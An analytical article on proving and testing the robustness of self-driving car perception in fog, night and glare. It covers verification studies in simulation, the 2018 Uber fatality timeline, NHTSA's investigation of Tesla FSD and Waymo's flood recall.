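Rapid progress in the tools gives some reason for optimism. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported eight participating teams in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and a year later there were 11. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It finished within 3% of the winner's score and gave no wrong answers, so building a strong verifier no longer takes years of specialist work. Proofs can also reach very large networks, such as VGG-16, if the disturbance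 is small enough. Engineers could start by verifying one component, such as a sign classifier, rather than a whole car.

The argument against proving bounds for detectors is that the difficulty grows too quickly. Elsaleh and colleagues made verification up to 1.9 times faster by reusing dead ends from earlier searches, and Ren and colleagues cut the average time by 17–30%. These gains are useful, but in the worst case each additional split doubles the work, so a 1.9-fold speed-up doesn't make up for even one more split. The only detectors with any proved claims in the 2026 competition come from 2023 benchmarks. Some developers of verifiers are also turning to weaker guarantees for large networks. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, can handle segmentation networks, but for larger networks and images it offers a method based on conformal prediction.

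More computing power will probably overcome part of this difficulty, especially for disturbances that depend on one or two numbers. A proof that a sign classifier tolerates a stated range of brightness and camera angle seems achievable, and would be useful evidence for that component. Fog and snow are harder because more computing power can't produce a disturbance set that matches real weather.

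## A proof tried on driving: steering in fog, at night and in low sun

A car's path depends on hundreds of images in a row, and steering errors may add up or cancel, so a proof about one image can't show whether the car stays in its lane. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) tried to get from proofs about single images to conclusions about lane keeping, using simulated cars that steer by camera. The cars' end-to-end networks output only a steering command, so the proofs don't have to deal with the overlapping boxes that make detectors so hard to verify.

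### Two roads and four small networks

The cars drove in the CARLA simulator on two roads, a highway loop and a 1.42-mile lap of an urban arterial road with tighter corners. They drove at a constant 20 mph (8.94 metres per second), and the network set the steering five times a second.

For each road, Ghalan and colleagues trained one network on clear conditions alone and another on clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. On the arterial, "low sun" means shadow rather than glare, because the terrain blocks the sun from the whole road. The headlights are off.

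Verifying a large network takes a lot of computation, so the researchers first trained a large network and then trained smaller ones to imitate it. The smaller networks for the highway have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs, and those for the arterial road have 50,944 and 101,888. The highway networks receive images of only 84 × 28 pixels.

### One dial between two images

At each sampled position, the simulator rendered a clear image and a degraded one from exactly the same camera position. A single number s, from 0 to 1, blends the two:

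x(s) = clear image + s × (degraded image − clear image)

The image is clear at s = 0 and shows the full fog, night or low sun at s = 1. A verifier from the CROWN family bounds the steering for every s from 0 to 1. It splits the range into 16 pieces to keep the bound tight.

Ghalan and colleagues had first tried the standard exponential formula for fog. It matched CARLA's fog images fairly well, accounting for about 85% of the variation (R² = 0.848). But the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to CARLA's, so a proof based on the formula would have covered the wrong disturbance. The researchers also left out rain, because CARLA draws it with a random element that two fixed images can't capture.

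Using a blend solves that problem at full strength but creates another one in between. A half-and-half blend is not thinner fog. These are the shares of an object's contrast that remain, if the full-strength fog has a visibility of 50 metres:

| Distance | Full fog | Half-and-half blend | Real fog of half the density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 55% | 77% | 74% |
| 40 m | 9% | 55% | 30% |
| 80 m | 0.8% | 50% | 9% |

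In the half-strength fog blend, half the contrast survives at every distance, which doesn't happen in uniform fog. A half-strength night image doesn't match dusk either, and a strength of 0.41 doesn't correspond to any visibility in metres.

### From a steering error to the edge of the lane

The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, so a centred car has this much room on each side:

(3.5 − 2.164) / 2 = 0.668 metres

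To convert this into a steering limit, Ghalan and colleagues use the bicycle model, which treats the car as if it had one front and one rear wheel. A constant steering error Δδ turns the car at a rate of (v/L) × Δδ, where v is the speed and L the distance between the axles, 3.005 metres. The heading error grows steadily, the sideways speed grows with it, and after T seconds the car has drifted by

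y = v² × T² × Δδ / (2L)

With T = 1.85 seconds, a drift of 0.668 metres corresponds to a steering error of 0.84°. The networks output steering as a fraction of a 70° maximum, so the limit is 0.84 / 70 = 0.0120.

T is how long an error lasts before the car either corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues fitted it to the highway drives and used the same value on the arterial. The limit shrinks with the square of the speed, so with the same T it would be only 0.09° at 60 mph. The highway results therefore provide little evidence about driving at normal highway speeds.

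The limit applies to a sustained error. An error in one frame lasts 0.2 seconds, and an opposite error soon afterwards largely cancels its effect on the car's path. When Ghalan and colleagues tested the worst single frame, they rejected networks that drove cleanly. They therefore measure how far the disturbance moves the steering at positions 1.6 seconds apart and average this over the whole lap. The proof succeeds if the average stays within ±0.0120 for every choice of disturbance strengths, including a different strength at each position.

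### Where proof and driving agree

Before running the verifier, Ghalan and colleagues had driven three laps in each condition at full strength. The distances in this table are the furthest the car strayed from the lane centre, with 0.67 metres as the limit:

| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | 0.40 m; proved | left lane; not proved | left lane; not proved |
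| Highway, all conditions | 0.11 m; proved | 0.26 m; proved | 0.16 m; proved |
| Arterial, clear only | left lane; not proved | left lane; not proved | left lane; not proved |
| Arterial, all conditions | 0.59 m; not proved | 0.30 m; not proved | 0.67 m; proved |

The proof and the simulated drives agree in all six highway cases and in four of the six arterial cases. In the other two, the car drove cleanly but the proof failed, so the disagreement is on the cautious side. Ghalan and colleagues found actual sequences of strengths, varying from one position to the next, that push the average steering deviation to 1.18 and 1.21 times the limit, so a loose bound did not cause these failures. Real fog can be patchy, but these sequences use whichever strength does the most harm at each 14-metre step, and no simulated drive included anything like them.

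The last row is a problem for the method because the proof succeeded in low sun, where the car used all the room it had, and failed at night, where the car stayed within 0.30 metres. This is partly because the proof compares the network's steering with its own steering on clear images, so it does not account for the 0.40 metres the car strayed even in clear conditions.

### Did the proof find a failure between the tests?

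The study's boldest claim concerns the arterial network trained only on clear conditions. These are its average steering deviations as multiples of the limit:

| Condition | At full strength | At the worst single strength |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 | 1.01 (strength 0.41) |
| Low sun | 0.37 | 1.87 (strength 0.60) |

The car would have passed in both conditions if tested only at full strength, yet it left its lane on every lap. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure lay between the test cases and that the proof revealed it.

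This doesn't follow, because the car drove only at full strength, and a violation at a strength of 0.41 can't explain why it left the lane at a strength of 1. The figures do show that the limit was wrong at full strength, since the car failed with an average deviation of 0.69, and even 0.37, of what it could supposedly tolerate. The highway network trained on clear conditions had the same problem in low sun, where no single strength broke the limit but the car still left its lane. So in three of the five cases where a car failed, the criterion would have passed the condition that caused the failure. The proof's result was correct only because the range it covered also included other strengths.

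The averaging is the likeliest cause. The arterial average covers 133 positions, or about three and a half minutes of driving, but the limit comes from an error that lasts 1.85 seconds. Suppose fog makes the network steer too far left by three times the limit at 10 of these positions and has no effect at the others. The average is

10 × 3 / 133 = 0.23

which is well within the limit, although an error that large would use up the room in the lane in about 1.1 seconds. A left error in one bend can also cancel a right error in another bend a kilometre later. Averaging over a few seconds at a time would fit the derivation much better, but would need positions closer together than 1.6 seconds.

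The fog result also depends on the fitted value of T. Reducing T from 1.85 to 1.84 seconds brings the figure of 1.01 back within the limit. At 1.5 seconds, a typical driver reaction time that the study cites to support its value, the fog figure falls to 0.66, while the low-sun figure would still exceed the limit at 1.23. Ghalan and colleagues report that their highway verdicts hold over a wide range of T, but give no such range for the arterial.

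They also stress that a proof covers all 10¹³³ combinations of ten strengths at each of 133 positions, which they call impossible to drive or to sample. But the worst average among them is easy to find. Because the average is a sum over positions, a tester can look for the worst strength at each position separately, which takes 1,330 runs of a small network. With only one setting to vary, dense sampling would give almost the same answer as the proof. The proof would be more useful with several settings, since sampling five of them at ten levels each would already require 100,000 images per position.

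The study shows that a verifier can check a steering network against a whole family of degraded images in minutes, which is an advance on checking tiny pixel changes. It doesn't yet show that the failures at intermediate strengths are real. Driving the car at strengths of 0.41 and 0.60 would be the obvious next test, and Ghalan and colleagues plan to do more driving of this kind. Even a successful proof covers only the sampled camera positions, and a car that has drifted towards the edge of its lane records different images.

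### Perception contracts

Instead of starting from the network's error, engineers can start from the error that the rest of the car can bear. A perception contract lists the acceptable perception outputs for each true state of the vehicle, such as being half a metre left of the lane centre. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it by two conditions:

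- Correctness: the vehicle stays safe as long as every output is on the list.
- Conformance: the real perception system's outputs are always on the list, in all the weather and light that the contract covers.

Engineers can often analyse correctness rigorously because it depends only on the control software and the vehicle's motion. Conformance depends on the camera, the weather and the network, and researchers have so far mostly tested it on samples.

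Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, did this for a simulated car that keeps its lane by day and at dawn. They divided the car's possible positions and headings into cells, and calculated for each cell how large a perception error could be without making the car's tracking worse. With the finest cells, more than 90% of the network's outputs stayed within this limit in several cells, but almost none did in others. When the car is already centred and pointing straight ahead, nearly any error makes its position slightly worse, so the limit is close to zero. This slight worsening is harmless on the road, but it means the proof doesn't cover the whole lane.

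A contract can also help set the boundaries of an operational design domain (ODD). Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) used one this way in *Refining Perception Contracts*, for an aircraft that lands by camera. They varied the ambient light and the angle of the sun, and removed the combinations for which they couldn't show a safe landing. One of these had nearly normal ambient light, but glare made the runway too bright for the network to find its reference points. Separate limits on brightness and sun angle could easily have missed it. In simulation, all 30 landings in the remaining conditions were safe, while 8 of 10 in the removed ones failed.

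However, the perception system met this contract in only 92.4% of samples, and the safety argument strictly requires 100%. The 30 safe landings are some evidence of safety, but a system with a true failure rate of almost 10% could also produce them. For a drone flying through gates in fog and poor light, the same method produced a contract that held in 72.4% of samples.

Miao and colleagues use a contract while the car is driving. They trained a second network on 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs to list the true states that could have produced a given output. The car then acts on the most dangerous state on the list. For example, if the detector reports a gap of 20 metres and the true gap could be anything from 14 to 23, the car behaves as if it were 14.

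The tests ran in CARLA, with a car that keeps its lane while following another vehicle. Three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering programs made 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With real detection networks, the car crashed or left its lane in all 45 scenarios with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of them safe, and the car took 2.8% longer on average to finish. In the other 12, the true state was missing from the list at some point.

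The results also varied greatly with the steering program:

| Steering program | Bad-weather scenarios made safe |
|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit, which steers towards a point ahead | 6 of 15 |
| Stanley, which corrects heading and distance from the lane centre | 12 of 15 |
| Simple geometric steering | 15 of 15 |

The weather and the detectors were the same in each row, so no single figure for tolerable perception error could apply to all three. A manufacturer that replaces its control software needs a new contract, even if the perception system hasn't changed. The approach is also better suited to wrong estimates than to false negatives, because if the detector misses the vehicle ahead, there may be no distance estimate to correct.

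### Following the car step by step

Closed-loop verification, which doesn't require a lap average or a fitted reaction time, starts with a small range of distances and speeds. The verifier calculates which images the camera could record, which distances the network could estimate from them, how hard the car could brake, and where it could be a moment later. It repeats this until the car has stopped or might have crashed.

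Researchers replace the camera with a small generator network, as in the competition benchmark on estimating distance. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, did this for a car braking for a stationary obstacle. They divided distances of up to 60 metres and speeds of up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells, and followed the car for up to 11.9 seconds at 20 steps per second. In their colour version, the image also depends on the height of the sun, from 0° to 90°, which someone can measure on a real road, unlike the strength of a blend.

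An earlier method, by Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, combined several control steps into one larger network to keep the bounds tight. It left many cells undecided:

| Images | Method | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
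| Grey | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, varying sun | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the new proofs work backwards from a collision to show that the car can't reach it from its current position. Nearly all the undecided cells in the last row are ones the researchers haven't analysed yet.

The verifier found crashes in 35% of the cells, but most of these crashes have little to do with vision. The simulated car can brake at no more than 7.93 m/s², so it needs 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. In about 32% of all starting states, even full braking from the first instant comes too late. The more useful result is the map of cells in which no height of the sun causes a crash.

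As with other generators, the map is valid only for the images the network generates, which here are 32 × 32 pixels. To make the colour version easier to verify, Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the original perception network, which uses attention, with a simpler one. In about ten processor-hours, they could prove 120 cells with the simpler network and 10 with the original. But the original estimated distance more accurately, with an average error of 0.17 metres instead of 0.38. A developer who wants a proof may therefore have to accept less accurate perception.

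Anyone who replaces a camera with a model should compare what the car does as well as what the images look like. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, found the same problem as with the fog formula in another simulated braking system. A new image generator cut the pixel error by two thirds, but the car's path still differed from its path with the simulator's own images by 5.3% of the possible range, as much as with the old generator. Training the new generator to match the braking commands as well as the pixels reduced the difference to 4.5%. On a simpler task, driving up a hill, the same change reduced it from 3.05% to 0.07%.

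For networks too large to verify, engineers can measure how often each error occurs and calculate the consequences. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) does this for a Boeing network that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. The network estimated the heading category correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. Over 40 steps from a good starting position, the calculated chance of straying too far was at most 3% in bright light and 55% in the dark. Pooling the two sets of images gave 31%, which is too high for bright light and too low for the dark.

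The calculation can handle a network of any size, but it gives a probability instead of a guarantee. It also draws a new perception error at every step, so it can understate the risk when one cause, such as a dark patch of taxiway, spoils many images in a row.

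## Cars on the road: crash records and defect investigations

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died after being hit by a self-driving car. A series of perception errors over several seconds, like those on the dark taxiway, contributed to the crash. The investigation is still one of the few public accounts of the output of a car's perception software before a fatal crash.

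### The Uber crash, second by second

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a summary from the US transport accident investigator, describes a dry road with street lighting. The car had cameras, radar and a lidar. Smart Cities Dive and *Blind Spot* summarise parts of the investigators' timeline, which runs as follows:

| Time before impact | What the software did |
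|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2–2.7 s | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 s | Returned to "other", treated her as stationary and partly in the lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | Recognised a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped the plan |
| 0.2 s | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently |

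The radar first detected Herzberg when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 70 km/h, so this was not a false negative. With a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car could have stopped in 46 metres. A test that ignored the object's class would have counted her as detected for most of the approach.

The classification errors mattered because the tracker discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time the software reclassified her. Without those positions, the software couldn't work out that she was walking into the car's path. It also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

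At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was doing 40 mph (64 km/h) and was about 21 metres from Herzberg. Braking at 6 m/s² then would have reduced the impact speed to about 28 km/h. But Uber had disabled emergency braking because it behaved erratically, and the software waited a second before reacting to an emergency in case it was a false alarm. The safety driver was watching a video on a phone, according to Fortune (2019), and didn't see Herzberg in time.

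The light at the time of a crash is a poor guide to its cause. A crash database would list this crash as happening in the dark, but darkness does not affect radar or lidar, and the system could have made the same sequence of misclassifications at noon.

Fortune also reports that Uber told the investigators its later software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That would have been early enough, but success on a scene the engineers already knew is weak evidence.

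### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

The largest current investigation of perception in poor visibility concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, and introduced a degradation detection system at the same time.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car killed a pedestrian. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, and NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) sets out its reasons. Between the two documents, the case grew and its focus moved:

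| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Crashes with a death | 1 | 1 |
| Crashes with an injury | 1 | 2 |
| Alleged failure | Not reacting appropriately to reduced visibility | Not detecting the degraded state and not warning the driver appropriately |

The new wording focuses the case on degradation detection. No camera can see through dense fog, so a regulator can hardly call every missed vehicle in fog a defect. It can more easily argue that a car should detect when its cameras have stopped working well and warn the driver.

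In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. The agency found further crashes in Tesla's answers, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These missed detections are false negatives that lasted long enough to cause a crash.

Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, if the cars had had the update, it might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them. NHTSA is concerned about both the original system and the updated one. In March the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it planned to examine six more incidents.

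NHTSA has to open an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, as a Reuters report in Malay Mail explains. The agency can also close the case without a recall, and opening the analysis doesn't mean it has found a defect. Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles don't give a failure rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how far those vehicles drove with FSD in glare, fog or dust.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla to reveal

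On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 requests for information. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) comes closer to a worst-case specification than most of the rules for approving cars, because it asks for performance in each condition separately. Set against what such a specification would need, it still has gaps:

| A worst-case specification needs | What NHTSA requested |
|---|---|
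| Detection distance in each condition | Maximum distances for detection and for classification in clear air, fog, smoke and glare |
| A physical measure of severity | Visibility or fog density, where Tesla knows it |
| The type of object | Not specified |
| How often the system misses an object | No rate for objects; counts of correct and wrong decisions for degradation detection |
| Combinations, such as fog at night | Not specified |
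| Time from obscuration to warning | Separate times for recognising the condition, alerting the driver and disengaging |
| Limits of the warning system | The conditions that it cannot recognise |

A maximum detection distance describes the best case. A system that detects a stopped car at 150 metres in one approach out of a hundred, and at 40 metres in the others, has a maximum of 150 metres. A safety argument requires the distance by which the system has detected the car in nearly every approach, and the share of approaches in which it fails. Distinguishing detection from classification is still useful, because Uber's car detected Herzberg at 110 metres but never classified her as a pedestrian.

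The requested times would be easier to turn into a limit. Suppose a Tesla at 100 km/h approaches a stopped vehicle that its cameras can't see. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs

27.8 × 1.5 + 27.8² / (2 × 6) = 106 metres

so the warning has to come at least 3.8 seconds before the car would hit the vehicle. A warning one second before impact comes at 28 metres, before most drivers have even reached the brake. NHTSA hasn't published the warning times in the nine crashes, but it has asked for the interval between the last visibility alert and each crash.

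The last row of the table has an unavoidable weakness, because Tesla can list only the unrecognised conditions that it knows about. The sum that Putze and colleagues propose also omits any condition that no engineer has thought of.

NHTSA also narrows the investigation by limiting reduced visibility to conditions that the car "cannot clear". A footnote gives rain and darkness as examples of conditions that wipers and headlights may clear, so the investigation mostly excludes ordinary night driving. Yet darkness had by far the largest effect on the camera in the track tests by Perez and colleagues.

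Other requests concern the trade-off between missed warnings and false alarms. NHTSA asks how Tesla reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether this made the system miss more real hazards. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A less prominent alert makes false alarms less annoying but real warnings easier to overlook. NHTSA also requests data on two versions of the software that triggers these alerts, including the number of training examples with fog, glare and dust, and the counts of hits, misses and false alarms. Engineers could use those counts to calculate the warning's recall and precision, provided that Tesla's test data resemble real road conditions.

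### Tesla's answers and its defence

Tesla had until 12 August to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including the one for details of each crash. The requests about detection distances, warning times and unrecognised conditions were still due on 12 August. By early December 2026, no answers were public, and NHTSA had neither closed the analysis nor announced a recall.

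The answers may never become public in full. In August 2025 NHTSA recorded that one of Tesla's earlier replies was entirely confidential, so outsiders can read only NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Tesla argues in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), which concerns data on eight incidents, that disclosure would reveal its software's capabilities and its methods of investigation to competitors. That commercial interest is legitimate, but confidentiality also keeps independent engineers from checking whether the update would have helped in three crashes or in none.

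Tesla's main technical argument is that a second kind of sensor can make perception worse. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages to its editor in which Elon Musk wrote that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise". Older car radars give this argument some support. They can't measure height well, so a bridge or an overhead sign can look like a stopped vehicle, and a car that relies on the radar may brake unnecessarily. In He and colleagues' tests with artificial fog, two detectors that used a camera and a lidar also did worse than an older detector that used only a lidar.

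But in fog the noise comes mainly from the camera, not the radar. The argument therefore supports changing how much weight the software gives each sensor as conditions change, rather than removing the radar, which still works. Musk conceded in the same messages that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but said no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla on this point, replies that such radars are now common.

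NHTSA has also requested all the material behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The document's contents aren't public. Electrek concludes that it almost certainly shows radar detecting what cameras miss, but bases this on the title, which is weak evidence.

According to NHTSA, Tesla said in April 2025 that "direct photon counting" eliminates degradation from glare. The method gives the network the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture. This could help a lot where processing has discarded detail in very bright or dark areas. It can't recover anything from pixels saturated by the sun, and it doesn't help with fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the lens. Tesla may well have test results showing how much glare the method handles, and the July request covers them.

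Newsday reports that Tesla has also defended itself to regulators and in court by arguing that it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. In a letter about a proposed function, Topka (2025), who heads NHTSA's defects office, notes that Tesla's manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive. Topka also expresses concern that the function would encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD.

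Tesla's argument is strongest for fog, because a driver can see fog and slow down without an alert. It is weaker for glare, because a driver with a sun visor may see the road well and have no reason to suspect that a camera behind the windscreen can't. NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes didn't know that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities. Tesla's publicity probably made this worse. The agency wants the company to justify statements including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

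### Robotaxis and the weather they avoid

A driverless taxi has nobody to take over, so operators mostly keep their cars off the road in the worst weather. California's 2022 permit for Cruise's driverless taxi service in San Francisco excluded heavy rain, heavy fog, heavy smoke, hail, sleet and snow. Cars already on the road when fog arrives have to stop somewhere. In April 2023, several driverless Waymo cars stopped in dense fog on a San Francisco street and blocked traffic.

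In the clearest recent failure in bad weather, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit in San Antonio on 20 April 2026. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, 3,791 in all, because the software might let a car slow down and then enter standing water, according to NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall (NHTSA, 2026).

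According to recall documents quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), the car "may slow but not stop" on faster roads after it detects a lane that may be impassable. So the perception system had at least partly worked. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) also reports that the software detected the risk but the car drove on. A test that scored only detection would have recorded a success, as it would have for much of the Uber car's approach to Herzberg.

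The public documents don't show how well the car judged the depth of the water. Depth is hard to judge from camera images because they show only the surface, and a wet road can look much like a flooded one. A car that stopped for every large puddle would block roads in ordinary rain.

Waymo's first remedy was to narrow the operational design domain (ODD). It tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while engineers worked on a permanent fix, according to The Next Web (2026). Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* adds that the company restricted access to faster roads where flash floods might occur. This reduces risk quickly without better perception, but it requires knowing where and when a flood is likely, and flash floods develop with little warning.

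Other Waymo recalls were unrelated to weather. One in May 2025 covered cars that could hit chains, gates and similar barriers, thin objects that sensors easily miss. Another, in late 2025, covered cars that drove past stopped school buses. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that NHTSA is now checking whether the school bus recall worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after the date of the remedy. A software recall can reach a whole fleet within days, but someone still has to show that the new version behaves differently on the road.

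Operators' caution also limits what outsiders can learn from crash records. A fleet that stays in its depot during an ice storm will have no crashes on ice, but its record won't show how well its sensors work there. An operator that gradually extends service into fog or snow could provide evidence for those conditions by publishing the minimum visibility at which it allows driving, along with the distance driven and number of crashes in each visibility band.

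### What crash reports leave out

Most public knowledge of crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 assistance comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes. For Level 2, the order applies if the system was active within 30 seconds of the impact. It doesn't cover near misses, or cases where the system failed to detect a pedestrian but the driver avoided them.

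Even reported crashes can be hard to interpret. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* describes two Teslas that stopped on busy freeways at night in October 2025. Other vehicles hit them, and both drivers died. The driver-assistance system may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, or stopped because the driver had fallen ill or asleep. In its reports, Tesla blacked out its account of each crash, the software version, and whether the system was meant to operate on that road.

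In a case brought by The Washington Post, a federal judge has since ruled that crash accounts and version data can stay confidential, but that NHTSA had not shown what harm would follow from releasing the ODD data, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). The ODD data would at least show how many crashes happened under conditions the system was designed for.

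Some crashes may be missing from the records. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Robotaxi data are also limited. When NHTSA asked Tesla in 2025 how its robotaxis would cope with poor weather, the company claimed that all its answers were confidential, InsideEVs reports.

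### Crash rates by light and weather

To find out whether a system is worse in fog than a human driver, researchers need crashes and mileage in fog for both. Companies rarely publish the mileage. Tesla's own figures, as Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports them, are for all conditions together:

| Group | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Teslas with FSD engaged | 5.1–5.7 million |
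| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | About 2.1 million |
| US average, by Tesla's estimate | About 699,000 |

The second row is the better comparison, because the US average includes older cars and different kinds of driving. It shows about a 2.6-fold advantage for FSD. But drivers choose when to engage the system, and many will take over when the weather gets bad, so the two groups of miles probably differ in difficulty.

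An advantage on average also leaves room for very poor performance in rare conditions. Suppose that 1% of FSD's miles are in fog, dust or strong glare, and that half its major collisions happen there. With 5.4 million miles per collision overall, it would have one every

5,400,000 × 0.01 / 0.5 = 108,000 miles

in those conditions. That is about 19 times the average rate for manually driven Teslas, and the overall figure would look exactly as good as it does now. The split is invented, and human drivers also crash more often in fog, but the published totals can't rule it out.

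Studies without mileage have to compare crashes with crashes. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents*, found that automated vehicles did better than human drivers in most situations, but that their odds of a crash at dawn or dusk were about five times as high. Changing light is a plausible cause, and fixed tests leave it out. Differences in when the vehicles drive could have a similar effect, though. If robotaxis did 20% of their driving at dawn and dusk and human drivers did 5%, and light made no difference to either, the odds ratio would still be

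(0.20 / 0.80) / (0.05 / 0.95) = 4.75

The same caution applies to an older NHTSA investigation of Teslas that hit emergency vehicles. The agency had identified 12 such crashes by October 2021, most of them after dark (Carrier Management, 2021). The PaniCar experiments found that flashing lights can make a detector's confidence rise and fall, so a perception failure is possible. But nobody published how often Teslas on driver assistance had passed emergency vehicles safely at night and by day.

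Such crashes may still be happening. On 13 October 2026, shortly before midnight, a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, but they have not confirmed that the system was active (Digital Trends, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, 2026).

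NHTSA's July request would fill only part of the gap, because it covers Tesla's mileage by month, model and driving mode, but not by weather or light. Glare would be the easiest condition to add, because the sun's position can be calculated from the date, time and place. Tesla could use each car's logged route and heading to work out how many miles FSD drove towards a low sun, then use cloud records to exclude overcast days. Fog is harder, because weather stations are often many kilometres apart and a fog bank can fall between them. Tesla would have to estimate visibility from the cars' own cameras, whose ability to recognise fog is in question.
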